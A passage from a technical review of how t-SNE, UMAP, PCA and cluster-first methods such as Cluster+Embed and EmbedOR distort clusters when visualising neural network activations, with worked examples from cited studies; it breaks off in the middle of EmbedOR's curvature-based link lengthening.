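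Yang and colleagues tried to get t-SNE to show the clusters in the three smaller data sets. Varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 and changing how heavy the tail of the map curve was didn't help. They also tried two other optimisation methods, one of which sets the step size and the length of early exaggeration automatically. These usually reached a lower loss, but the clusters were no clearer. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed clear clusters in all three data sets, but its maps had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own. The clusters are therefore missing because of the t-SNE objective, which gives shapeless maps of these data a lower loss, and not because of poor optimisation.

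Li and Mossel prove that t-SNE can reach zero loss with a useless map. If all the points are equidistant, every pair has the same similarity, and t-SNE can match those similarities exactly only by putting all the points on the same spot. This happens partly because the plane has no room for the equal distances and partly because the objective favors a single dot over any spread-out layout. They also prove a similar collapse for random points on a high-dimensional sphere when σ_i is the same fixed number for every point.

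The counter-examples also have a weakness, because blocks along the diagonal show that few links cross between clusters, but not that each cluster is well connected internally. If a cluster of 20,000 points consists of hundreds of fragments with few links between them, a map with many small groups may represent the similarities fairly faithfully, even though it hides the larger pattern. This is quite possible with about 30 effective neighbours per point. The Shuttle, IJCNN and TomoRadar maps would then falsely merge the large clusters and also split each one into small groups.

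Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the proofs that t-SNE separates clusters. At perplexity 30, between 83% and 91% of the within-cluster pairs in Shuttle, IJCNN and TomoRadar had a lower similarity than Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires. Yang and colleagues then tested the conditions of Arora and colleagues on nine data sets, with values of γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and none of the data sets met the requirement for well-separated clusters at any value.

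These failures do not explain the shapeless maps, however. MNIST also breaks both sets of conditions, with 65% of its pairs below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum, yet t-SNE separates its digits. A researcher therefore can't use the conditions to predict which kind of map t-SNE will produce.

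## What plots of real network activations have got right and wrong

Many researchers treat t-SNE and UMAP plots as pictures of what a network has learned. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that use such plots to check whether a network extracts the right features. The list doesn't show how often the plots lead to wrong conclusions. To find out, someone would have to compare each plot with the activations behind it.

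### Judging a network by its plot

Draganov and Dohn tested whether their colleagues could tell from such plots how well a network had learned. They trained VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, on the MNIST digits with a low learning rate, and used both t-SNE and UMAP to map the activations of its last convolutional layer at four points during training. The network's accuracy was above 90% at three of the points and 72% at the other. The colleagues were asked to pick out the least accurate point from the plots, and were right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

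The test was informal, and the number of participants is unknown. If five out of ten people chose correctly, there is about an 8% chance that people guessing at random would do at least as well. If it was ten out of 20, the chance is about 1%. The plots may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

The plots were a poor guide to accuracy, but it is also unclear whether the maps misrepresented the activations. VGG11 has further layers after the last convolutional one, and those may have caused most of the errors. The digits could then have been well separated in the mapped layer even at 72% accuracy, just as the untrained network of Rauber and colleagues already kept most images of the same digit together. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to measure how well the digits were separated before projection.

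Similar plots can also lead researchers to conclude that two networks have similar representations. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 24 neurons to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Kumar then removed the 95% of weights closest to zero, without retraining. This left the hidden neurons with an average of about 40 of their 784 input connections. The t-SNE maps of the hidden layer before and after pruning both showed two compact clusters. Kumar described the maps as "qualitatively identical" and inferred that the pruned network had preserved the geometry of the original.

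The network's performance alone shows that the two digits remained separate after pruning. The output neuron divides the space of the hidden layer with a flat boundary, and pruning barely reduced the network's score, so a flat boundary must still have separated most 4s from most 9s.

The claim that pruning preserved the geometry is much stronger, and t-SNE is a poor test of it. The map would have looked much the same if pruning had halved every distance, or had moved the two clusters closer together without changing which points were neighbours.

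Draganov and Dohn demonstrate the same problem for UMAP with simple three-dimensional shapes. They mapped a flat sheet of points, the same sheet with a line of points sticking out of it, and a sheet with occasional large deviations in the third dimension. The UMAP maps looked alike, although PCA and Isomap showed the differences. Adding 10 or 20 points to the surface of a Swiss roll left its shape unchanged but changed the UMAP map considerably. Whether a UMAP map changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the geometry has changed.

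### Overlaps that the activations do not have

Bergam and colleagues produced a clear false merge in data from a language model. They used RoBERTa to compute an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, for each of 2,225 BBC news articles about business, entertainment, politics, sport or technology. They then added 220 artificial points and ran t-SNE again. The added points could halve the articles' silhouette score, which measures how well the five topics are separated on the map.

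The error in this experiment almost certainly arose in the mapping, since the topics lost their separation only on the map. Both runs used the same article embeddings, so the distances between them and their silhouette score in the original space could not have changed.

To make the artificial points, Bergam and colleagues first used the k-means algorithm to divide the data into two clusters, each with a centre. Each new point was the average of one of these centres and ten randomly chosen articles. Such averages lie near the middle of the data, so they can act as hubs for articles on several topics.

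Adding 1,100 points far from the articles did not damage the topic clusters on the t-SNE map, even though there were five times as many of them. The position of the extra points therefore mattered more than their number. Distant points affected UMAP more and could make the topics on its maps less distinct.

Ordinary data may contain inputs that lie between groups, such as an article about a football club's finances. Many such inputs could have an effect similar to that of the 220 added averages, and there would be no reason to remove them as artefacts.

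Overlaps can also appear without any added points. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a tool for examining the layers of image networks. Each channel in a convolutional layer responds to one kind of visual pattern across the image. The tool reduces each channel to a single number, such as its overall strength, and maps each image's list of numbers to a point. Each point therefore summarizes an image's activations, and two images with the same patterns in different places can have the same summary.

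Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues give an example in which two classes merged on the map, but k-means, run on the data before projection, separated them. In another example, an image landed far from the rest of its class, although k-means had put it in the same cluster as the others. The tool outlines the k-means clusters on the map so that users can see where the clusters and the map differ.

K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so the evidence is how closely those clusters match the classes, whose labels k-means was not given. The tool therefore also shows how many images of each class are in each cluster.

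### Clusters that come from the method

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also compared maps made with PCA, multidimensional scaling (MDS), t-SNE and UMAP, using two layers of the image classifier InceptionV3. They found that the clusters of t-SNE and UMAP "look visually better". They made UMAP the default, partly because it is faster and has fewer settings to adjust.

Choosing a method by how its clusters look favours methods that show false separation. The paper is also inconsistent about what the gaps between clusters mean. The caption to the comparison describes t-SNE and UMAP as preserving global distances between classes, and MDS and PCA as more focused on local structure and variance. But the main text correctly describes MDS as preserving pairwise distances and t-SNE as emphasising local structure.

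The tool's maps still led to a plausible discovery. With 20 images loaded, the "ox" class split into two clusters, and so did "bison". One ox cluster contained musk oxen and the other bulls. The bison clusters differed in whether the animals stood in cold or warm surroundings. Musk oxen and bulls are different animals that share a label, so the network may well represent them differently. The evidence for the bison is weaker, because comparing any two groups of about ten photographs will usually turn up some difference, which may not be what separated them on the map.

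Clusters with no such explanation appeared in a neural network used as a radio receiver. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the layers of DeepRx, a convolutional network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal, sort signals into distinct types. For each signal, they described the distribution of activations in every channel with ten numbers, then looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves the remaining points unassigned.

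Tuononen and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster data from a layer near the output, both directly and after UMAP had reduced the data to five dimensions. Clustering directly gave 139 clusters, while clustering after UMAP gave 1,176, which had no clear physical interpretation. The 139 were easier to interpret, and some lay at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio. The researchers suspected that UMAP had torn a continuous shape into pieces.

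Their results for an earlier layer support this suspicion. The table shows how many clusters HDBSCAN found among 40,000 signals for different values of its minimum cluster size, the smallest group it counts as a cluster.

| Minimum cluster size | Clusters without UMAP | Clusters after UMAP to five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1,014 |
| 7 | 10 | 579 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 236 |
| 13 | 2 | 218 |
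| 15 | 2 | 2 |

After UMAP, small changes in the minimum cluster size could take the number of clusters from hundreds to two and back to hundreds. The number would not jump like this if the signals formed well-defined groups. Without UMAP, it stayed between 2 and 10. At a minimum cluster size of 5, one cluster contained 33,063 signals and the other seven contained 52 in total.

The lack of room on a plane cannot explain these fragments, because UMAP mapped the signals into five dimensions. Their size suggests that they may be small clumps in the nearest-neighbour graph, like the ones t-SNE produced from pure noise at low perplexity. At a minimum cluster size of 5, the 1,014 clusters averaged 19 signals each, which is close to UMAP's default of 15 neighbours.

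The results without UMAP are also imperfect. HDBSCAN can perform poorly in many dimensions, so it could have missed some real groups. When Tuononen and colleagues ran it on the raw activations of this network, it usually left every signal unassigned. But the UMAP clusters are unlikely to be the missing groups, because they changed erratically and, in the layer near the output, corresponded to no known property of the signals.

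### What the receiver maps got right

Tuononen and colleagues stopped using UMAP to prepare data for clustering but still used it to draw two-dimensional maps. On these maps, the signals formed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, and they concluded that this ratio is the main factor in the network's internal representation.

This conclusion has better support than the 1,176 clusters. UMAP did not receive the signal-to-noise ratios, so it could not have used them to order the points. The band appeared in several layers and with different ways of preparing the activations. The single dominant cluster found in the original data is also consistent with a continuous arrangement. Conventional receivers adjust gradually to noise, so a trained network could reasonably do the same.

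The exact shape of the band is less certain. With one way of preparing the activations it was a single path, and with another it had two branches that met at low signal-to-noise ratios. HDBSCAN cannot show how far apart the branches are, because they meet and it could therefore put them in one cluster even if their other ends were far apart.

The maps also seem to have been right in a case where they showed no pattern. Tuononen and colleagues coloured the points by delay spread, a measure of how widely the echoes of a signal are spaced in time, and saw no pattern in either of the two layers whose raw activations they mapped. This could have been a false merge, so they tested whether the activations contained the information by training separate networks to predict the delay spread from them. These networks did poorly on every layer of DeepRx, mostly predicting values near the average whatever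 the input.

The receiver's limited resolution makes this result more believable. At the bandwidth used, it cannot distinguish echoes less than about 174 nanoseconds apart, and the delay spreads in the data ranged from 10 to 300 nanoseconds. The failure of one kind of predictor does not prove that the activations contain no information about delay spread, but it is much better evidence than the absence of a pattern on a map.

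### A separation that appears with two methods

PCA and UMAP distort clusters in different ways, so a gap that appears with both is less likely to come from the method. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports such a gap in the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. These models are a series of blocks, each with two main components. Attention moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total that passes through the whole network.

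Ning and colleagues ran passages from old books through the models and recorded the attention and MLP outputs in the middle blocks. In both the PCA and UMAP plots, the attention outputs occupied a different region from the MLP outputs. These clusters reflect where in the network a vector was recorded, whereas clusters in most plots of activations reflect differences between inputs.

The two plots showed slightly different things. For PCA, Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors from all passages at each position, using 128 passages for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA, so the gap in the PCA plot is between averages. If the passages vary independently, averaging 128 of them makes the random spread of each cluster about 11 times smaller without changing the distance between clusters. Two groups whose individual vectors overlap heavily could therefore still look far apart in the plot.

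Each UMAP plot showed 500,000 individual vectors, so averaging cannot explain the separation in those plots, although UMAP could have exaggerated the gap. Together, the plots are good evidence that the two components produce different outputs on average and that individual outputs tend to group by component, but they do not establish how far apart the groups are.

After a reviewer questioned UMAP's stability, Ning and colleagues repeated their UMAP runs. The GPT-2 maps showed the same patterns every time. The LLaMA maps always separated attention outputs from MLP outputs, but they sometimes had a few distant outliers, which squeezed nearly all the other points into a small part of the plot. Of the six runs the paper presents, outliers compressed the main group moderately in two and severely in one.

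They could rule out unusually large activations as the explanation, because this version of UMAP compared only the directions of the vectors and ignored their lengths. They could also rule out vectors of almost zero length, whose directions can be essentially random. The remaining explanations were vectors with truly unusual directions or poorly chosen UMAP settings.

These outliers behaved differently from those in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, where UMAP tended to pull outliers into the clusters. A reader therefore cannot assume that UMAP always hides outliers or that a distant point on the map is truly unusual. For LLaMA, the main finding held in every run, but the spacing between and within the groups depended on whether outliers appeared.

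Outliers also affected the PCA plots, for a reason that was easier to identify. In the middle blocks of both models, the vectors at the first position of a text were far longer than the rest. A few extreme points like these can dominate the axes of a PCA map and hide the structure among the other vectors, so Ning and colleagues left them out of many plots.

### Plots of weights

Some plots that look like maps of activations show the network's weights, or the weights of another network trained to analyse it. Weights stay the same for every input, so a cluster of weights is not a group of inputs that produce similar activations.

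In GPT-2, a pattern in the activations matches one in the weights. The model learns a vector for each position in a text and adds it to the representation of the token there. Earlier researchers had found that these vectors, which are weights, form a kind of helix. Ning and colleagues averaged the model's activations over passages and layers and plotted them along every pair of the first six PCA axes. All 15 plots showed a clear, regular pattern across the positions. The helix in the weights offers an independent explanation for this pattern, and a single projection is less likely to have created it because it appears in all 15 plots.

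LLaMA does not add position vectors, so it has no similar weights to compare. In plots of its activations, early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones, but only along the first few axes. Ning and colleagues say the plots alone are not enough to determine whether this comes from how LLaMA encodes position or from each successive token having more earlier text available.

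Researchers might also map the weights of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in cells. For Geneformer, each layer had 4,608 features in a 1,152-dimensional space.

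The features were nearly at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Its average absolute value over all pairs of features was between 0.033 and 0.040, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in 1,152 dimensions. If every direction has length 1, the distance between a typical pair of features is therefore within about 2% of √2, or 1.41. No flat map can show thousands of points at almost equal distances, so even a map without visible clusters would distort their arrangement.

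But the average can be low even when there are clusters. Suppose the 4,608 features formed 100 equal groups, with a cosine of 0.5 between members of the same group and random angles between groups. Only about 1% of pairs would be in the same group, so the average would be about 0.028, lower than the value measured in any layer. The average cosine therefore cannot show whether a shapeless map of the features accurately depicts nearly random directions or wrongly merges many small groups.

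Kendiukhov found groups by linking features that were active together more often than chance would predict, rather than by comparing their directions. An algorithm for finding communities in networks then sorted nearly all the features into 6 to 12 groups per layer. In the first layer, these groups corresponded to functions such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. Features with almost unrelated directions can therefore belong to the same group, and a map based only on direction might not show this.

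PCA would also miss much of what these autoencoders found. The 50 main axes of variation in each Geneformer layer together explained only 31% to 38% of the variance in the activations, compared with 77% to 85% for the autoencoders. A PCA map uses just two axes, so it would leave out most of the variation. Only 189 of Geneformer's 82,525 features had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the 50 axes in their layer, and Kendiukhov describes the rest as invisible to this kind of analysis. That is too strong, because a feature can lie almost entirely within the space spanned by several axes without being close to any one of them. For example, a feature with a cosine of 0.4 to each of six axes has 96% of its squared length in the space they span.

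## Maps that find the clusters first and then place them

t-SNE and UMAP group points and arrange them at the same time, so a reader can't tell which points the method treated as a group. A *cluster-preserving map* separates the two jobs. Software first looks for clusters in the original space, then arranges them on the plane so that each stays together and apart from the others.

Cluster+Embed, the method of Coda and colleagues, finds the clusters first and then places them on the plane, in steps that a user can inspect one by one. It makes room by stretching the distances between clusters by an amount the user knows.

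### The steps of Cluster+Embed

1. *Cluster the original points.* Any clustering algorithm will do. For most of their real data, Coda and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely linked groups in the nearest-neighbour graph.
2. *Flatten each cluster on its own*, with PCA, Isomap or another method. Each cluster gets the two axes that suit it best, because it no longer has to share them with the rest.
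3. *Place the flat clusters* by sliding, turning and flipping them, without changing their shapes.

The third step minimises a *stress*, the total squared mismatch between distances on the map and their targets:

$$\min_{T_1,\dots,T_\kappa}\ \sum_{i<j}\ \sum_{l\in C_i}\ \sum_{m\in C_j}\big(\alpha\,\delta_{lm}-\|T_i(y_l)-T_j(y_m)\|\big)^2$$

Here κ is the number of clusters, δ_lm is the original distance between points l and m, y_l is the position of point l in its own flattened cluster, and T_i is the motion that places cluster i. The distance δ can be measured in a straight line or, as in Isomap, along a path through the data. The sum covers only pairs of points in different clusters, because the distances inside a cluster no longer change. With α = 1, the target distances are the original ones. A larger α multiplies every target distance between clusters by the same factor without changing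 the size of the clusters.

In the first example, the two true statements flatten to a line 2 units long, and so do the two false statements. With α = 1, the software can place the lines side by side, 5.1 units apart, and match every distance exactly. With α = 2, the lines stay the same length but lie about 10.5 units apart, which raises each point's silhouette score from 0.62 to 0.81.

Coda and colleagues find the motions by holding the largest cluster in place and adding the others one at a time. For each cluster, they try a grid of angles and both mirror images, and search numerically for the best shift. This lowers the stress step by step, but it doesn't guarantee the best arrangement.

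### How far to stretch

Coda and colleagues suggest a rule for α based on their estimate that a ring of radius r has room for about 2πr/τ clusters of average diameter τ. If the radius is α times the average distance Δ between clusters, all κ clusters fit when

$$\alpha = \max\left(1,\ \frac{\kappa\tau}{2\pi\Delta}\right).$$

The printed definition of Δ contains a slip. It sums the average distances Δ_ij over all pairs with i < j and divides by κ(κ − 1), which is twice the number of pairs. As printed, Δ is therefore half the average distance, which doubles the second term of the rule.

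The ten Gaussian clusters show that Coda and colleagues used the full average distance. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, two points in different clusters are about 7.05 apart on average. With a diameter of 7.32, the rule then gives 73.2/(2π × 7.05) ≈ 1.65, the value they report. Half the distance would have given 3.3. Code based on the printed formula should therefore divide by κ(κ − 1)/2.

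The rule is only a rough guide. It assumes a ring of radius αΔ, which is 7.05 before any stretching, but the clusters had settled into a ring of radius 4.40. Doubling the distances (α = 2) removed almost all of the overlap.

### What the stretching gains

Coda and colleagues scored their maps by the recall of each point's 30 nearest neighbours and by how well the maps kept the order of the distances between clusters. The second score, listed as cluster order in the table below, is the correlation between the ranking of the average distances between classes on the map and the original ranking. A score of 1 means the order is the same.

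On the MNIST digits, Cluster+Embed with α = 1.75 had a recall of 0.37, compared with 0.41 for t-SNE, 0.09 for PCA and 0.12 for landmark Isomap, a faster version of Isomap that measures paths to a few hundred chosen points. For cluster order, Cluster+Embed scored 0.73 and t-SNE 0.59. Stretching accounts for part of Cluster+Embed's recall. With α = 1, recall was 0.26, probably because the clusters overlapped, which put points from other clusters among each point's neighbours.

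Cluster+Embed's lead in cluster order depends partly on the choice of distance. Coda and colleagues used path lengths both to place the clusters and to score the maps. When they used straight-line distances for both instead, Cluster+Embed scored 0.45, t-SNE 0.38 and landmark Isomap 0.48.

The table gives results for three other data sets: photographs of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), cells from lab-grown human brain tissue, and cells from the mouse cortex. The rule gave α values of 1.70, 1.45 and 4.27, respectively.

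| Method | Clothes: recall | Clothes: order | Human cells: recall | Human cells: order | Mouse cells: recall | Mouse cells: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster+Embed | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| t-SNE | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| UMAP | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Landmark Isomap | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| PCA | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

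t-SNE kept the most neighbours every time. PCA kept the order of the mouse clusters better than Cluster+Embed did, but lost most of the neighbours. Cluster+Embed is a compromise that does fairly well on both scores. None of these data sets came from inside a neural network, so its performance on activations is untested here.

### Why the stress rises on the mouse cells

The mouse cells needed the most stretching because the clustering step found 46 clusters. Raising α from 1 to 4.27 lifted recall from 0.22 to 0.56, but it also raised the normalised stress from 0.27 to 3.16. If d is the original distance between two points and e their distance on the map, this stress is

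$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum (d-e)^2}{\sum d^2}}.$$

Most of the rise comes from the size of the map. If a perfect map grew to 4.27 times its size, every e would be 4.27d and the stress would be 3.27, although the arrangement would be just as accurate. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) show in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* that they could rank three maps of the same flower measurements in any order by stress just by resizing them, even though one map scattered the points at random.

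They fix this by resizing each map to fit the original distances as well as possible before calculating the stress. By this measure, stretching the mouse map improved its score slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26, while t-SNE and UMAP both scored 0.40.

However, the corrected score understates how much Cluster+Embed distorts the data. Stretching enlarges the gaps but not the clusters, so shrinking the whole map to about a quarter of its size restores the gaps but leaves the clusters far too narrow. This barely affects the score because, with 46 equal clusters, only about 2% of all pairs of points would lie within a cluster, and those pairs have the shortest distances.

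The gaps on the stretched map are therefore about four times too wide relative to the clusters. But readers can estimate this exaggeration from α, while t-SNE has no equivalent number.

### A wrong clustering becomes neat islands

The main objection to Cluster+Embed is that the map shows whatever clusters the clustering step produced. The placing step cannot distinguish a real boundary from an arbitrary one.

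People often cluster activations that have no clear groups. *pandemonium* (2026), which presents software for exploring clustered data, uses a network with eight hidden neurons that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The network's activation vectors fall along lines and planes where some neurons are close to zero, and the paper finds no well-separated clusters. It still divides the vectors into four groups to examine how regions of activation space relate to the network's inputs. This is a reasonable use of clustering, but a map that pushed the four groups apart would suggest four distinct kinds of representation.

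A large layer makes the problem worse, even without stretching. Suppose 2,000 activation vectors from 512 neurons form a single round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, and a clustering algorithm cuts the cloud in half. Two vectors are typically 32 apart, whether or not they are in the same half. PCA keeps only two of the 512 directions, so it flattens each half to a disc about 13 across. The placing step then positions the discs so that points in one are, as nearly as possible, 32 away from points in the other. This leaves a gap of about 19 between the halves on the map, although there is no gap between them in activation space.

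This happens because flattening removes most of the distance within each cluster, while the placing step restores the full distance between clusters. The same mismatch widens the gaps between real clusters.

Coda and colleagues tested how much the number of clusters matters by varying it on MNIST, with α fixed at 1.75.

| Clusters found in step 1 | Neighbour recall | Cluster order |
|---|---|---|
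| 4 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Using too few clusters lowered both recall and the cluster-order score. Using too many lowered only the cluster-order score, so recall can't be used to detect when the map splits a group. Calculating the cluster-order score requires the digit labels, which a researcher looking for unknown groups doesn't have.

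The arrangement of the clusters was more stable than their boundaries. When the algorithm divided a digit into several clusters, the pieces usually landed near one another, although the pieces of the 8s were separated with 16 and 24 clusters. On the human brain cells, both scores hardly changed between 7 and 28 clusters.

A clustering algorithm can produce the right number of clusters and still group the data incorrectly. In an earlier version of the paper, Coda and colleagues had the algorithm divide 5,000 digits into ten groups. It put the 4s and 9s together, split the 1s in two, and split the 5s in two, with most of the 3s joining one half of the 5s. The clustering and the labels agreed on whether two images belonged together for 92.4% of pairs, compared with about 82% for a random division into ten equal groups. Running k-means on a t-SNE map of the same digits scored 93.0%, so the separate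 clustering step was no more accurate.

The choice of α can also determine what a reader concludes. The human brain cells came from several stages of development. With a small α, the clusters formed a connected path, and all thirteen were clearly separated only at α = 4. Between α = 2 and α = 4, recall rose only from 0.37 to 0.38 and cluster order fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. A researcher could not use these scores to choose between drawing a continuous process and drawing thirteen separate types.

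Coda and colleagues reply that t-SNE also clusters the data, during early exaggeration, and that their method makes this step explicit and easier to control. This reply has merit because the list of cluster members exists before the map is drawn, so a researcher can try another clustering algorithm or measure the clusters in the original space. In the example of the divided cloud, comparing distances would reveal the error, because two points in the same half are typically 32 apart in activation space but only about 3 apart on the map. But someone who sees only the finished plot can't make these checks, and needs to know at least the clustering method, the number of clusters and α.

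### Other ways to place clusters

Several other methods start by clustering. Hernández-León and Caro (2022), in *Cluster-based multidimensional scaling embedding tool for data visualization*, combine multidimensional scaling with k-medoids, which builds each cluster around one of its own points. They designed part of the method for atomic structures. *CBMAP* (2024) finds cluster centres, calculates how strongly each point belongs to each centre, and tries to reproduce those values on the map. In principle, this lets a point between two clusters stay between them.

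*Hierarchical Nearest Neighbor Graph Embedding for Efficient Dimensionality Reduction* (Sarfraz, Koulakis and colleagues, 2022) introduces h-NNE, a method that builds a hierarchy of clusters. It links each point to its nearest neighbour, replaces each connected group with its average, and repeats the process on the averages. To draw the map, it starts from a PCA projection and moves each group into its own disc. h-NNE was much faster than t-SNE and UMAP on features that the image network ResNet-50 had computed for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, and its trustworthiness was competitive with theirs.

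This procedure finds groups in any data. Sarfraz and colleagues cite a theorem that n points scattered uniformly at random over a square form about 0.31n groups in the first round, so 1,000 structureless points would give about 310. In the version with a guarantee, each group's disc has a radius of at most a third of the distance to the nearest other group. At least a third of the line between two group centres therefore stays empty, whether or not the original data had a gap there. In practice, Sarfraz and colleagues often use larger discs, which lets some points cross the borders.

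### Keeping cluster membership predictable

Gildenblat and Pahnke (2025), in *Preserving clusters and correlations*, don't move clusters as rigid pieces. They start with random positions and adjust every point to meet two aims:

- *Clusters.* They cluster the original data several times, into between 4 and 64 groups. For each clustering, a linear classifier learns to predict a point's cluster from its two map coordinates, and the points move to make the prediction easier.
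- *Correlations.* They choose a set of reference points and measure every point's distance to them. The points move so that these distances correlate as strongly as possible with the original ones.

Over nine data sets, the distances on their maps had an average correlation of 0.83 with the original distances, compared with 0.71 for PCA and 0.44 for UMAP. The average of four neighbourhood scores was 0.933, close to UMAP's 0.94. Three of the data sets were ResNet-50 features of photographs. On one of these, CIFAR, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.54 for PCA and 0.40 for UMAP. Trustworthiness on CIFAR was 0.86, between PCA's 0.77 and UMAP's 0.90.

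The correlations are high partly because the method optimises an approximation of the score. They still show that a flat map can keep long distances better than PCA does while losing fewer neighbours.

The cluster aim is weaker evidence about groups. The classifier can separate two clusters with a boundary and no gap, so clusters that are far apart in activation space may touch on the map. It can also learn an arbitrary division, because the points can move to whichever side makes their cluster predictable. Gildenblat and Pahnke found that using more clusters, such as 256, produced more isolated groups on the Fashion-MNIST images. They also noticed that points from the same cluster tended to form lines, which they attribute to the classifier. A researcher could easily mistake those lines for a property of the network.

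The correlation aim also works without the clusters. When Gildenblat and Pahnke added it to UMAP, the correlation on the CIFAR features rose from 0.40 to 0.56, and trustworthiness fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

### Drawing overlaps instead of removing them

Malkai, Lu and Cohen-Or (2021) designed *Clusterplot* to show how much classes overlap in the original space. The method needs class labels, so it can't discover unknown groups. It divides each class into small regions of similar size and uses UMAP to place the centre of each region on the plane. It then measures the overlap between regions by their nearest-neighbour links. For example, if 150 of the 1,000 links from one region lead to another, the overlap is 0.15. The method repeatedly finds the pair of regions whose overlap on the map differs most from their overlap in the original space, and moves one of them closer or farther away.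 Finally, it draws each class as a smooth blob.

Malkai and colleagues tested this on features from several networks. They trained two autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on MNIST. The blobs overlapped more when the autoencoder compressed each image to 4 numbers than when it used 32. A classifier also confused the digits more often with 4 numbers, which is useful support because its errors don't depend on the layout of the map. In another network, the overlaps shrank during training and had almost disappeared when accuracy reached 98.5%.

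Malkai and colleagues describe a set of ten dog breeds as a difficult case for the method. On features from two networks, MobileNet and DenseNet, the blob for Afghan hounds overlapped those of all nine other breeds. The flat map may be part of the reason, since a blob that touches two distant classes must stretch across whatever lies between them.

Twenty participants took 7.6 seconds on average to judge whether two classes overlapped when they used the blobs, and 10.5 seconds when they used a table of overlaps. They made two errors with the blobs and eight with the table. This shows that the blobs are easy to read, but Malkai and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary t-SNE or UMAP plot.

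Another option is to leave the points where an ordinary map puts them and draw outlines around clusters found in activation space, as Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues' tool does. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) outlines clusters on a PCA map, which it uses only as a "spatial scaffold". The method links every pair of activation vectors closer than some threshold and counts each connected group as a cluster. As the threshold grows, the groups merge. In a vision transformer trained to recognise ten kinds of object, the classes merged quickly in layer 9 but stayed apart over a wider range of thresholds in layer 11. Athreya and Rosen also applied the method to ResNet-50 and to a version of BERT that finds names in text.

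These outlines can reveal a false merge without creating a new gap. But the clusters depend on a threshold, and by default Athreya and Rosen choose the threshold whose clusters best match the class labels. A good match between outlines and labels is therefore partly a result of that choice. Their score also favours splitting, because it gives a weight of 0.7 to keeping different classes out of the same cluster and only 0.3 to keeping each class in one piece. With 20 images from each of ten classes, leaving all 200 images unconnected would score 0.715, while joining them all would score 0.37. Users can instead set the threshold by hand without looking at the labels.

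## Maps that change the distances or the objective to keep clusters apart

A method can also keep clusters apart without identifying them first. EmbedOR lengthens the distances between clusters before it draws the map. Stochastic Cluster Embedding and DREAMS keep the original distances and change the objective that t-SNE minimises.

Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cluster-Preserving Visualizations with Curvature-Based Stochastic Neighbor Embeddings*, designed EmbedOR to avoid both breaking up connected data and missing real clusters. It has three steps:

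1. Build the nearest-neighbour graph and measure the curvature of every link.
2. Lengthen the links with low curvature, then find the shortest path between every two points, as Isomap does.
3. Draw a map from the path lengths, using parts of t-SNE and UMAP.

### The curvature of a link

*Ollivier-Ricci curvature* measures how close the surroundings of two linked points are to each other. *Network geometry and market instability* explains this with balls around two points. The balls are closer together, on average, than their centres if the space is positively curved, and farther apart if it is negatively curved. In a graph, a point's neighbours take the place of the ball.

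For a link between x and y, imagine a pile of sand spread evenly over the other neighbours of x. We want to move it until it lies evenly over the other neighbours of y, using as few steps along the graph as possible. If W is the average number of steps per grain, the curvature is

$$\kappa(x,y) = 1 - W(\mu_x, \mu_y),$$

where μ_x and μ_y are the two even spreads. Sand never needs more than three steps (back to x, across to y and out again), so the curvature lies between −2 and 1.

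A stray link between two clusters joins two points, x and y, whose other neighbours are in different clusters. Few of those neighbours are linked to the other cluster, so most of the sand has to move the full three steps. If x and y have four other neighbours each and no other link connects the two clusters, the curvature is −2. Adding a link between a neighbour of x and a neighbour of y raises it only to −1.5. When x and y are in the same cluster, they share many neighbours, and the sand on those neighbours can stay where it is. *Ollivier-Ricci Curvature-Based Method to Community Detection in Complex Networks* found positive curvature on the links within clusters, both in an artificial network and in a network of Florentine families.

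### How EmbedOR lengthens the links

EmbedOR multiplies the length of each link by an "energy" that rises as the curvature falls:

$$\mathcal{E}(\kappa;p) = \left(1 - \frac{\log(\kappa+2) - \log 2}{\log(3/2)}\right)^p + 1$$

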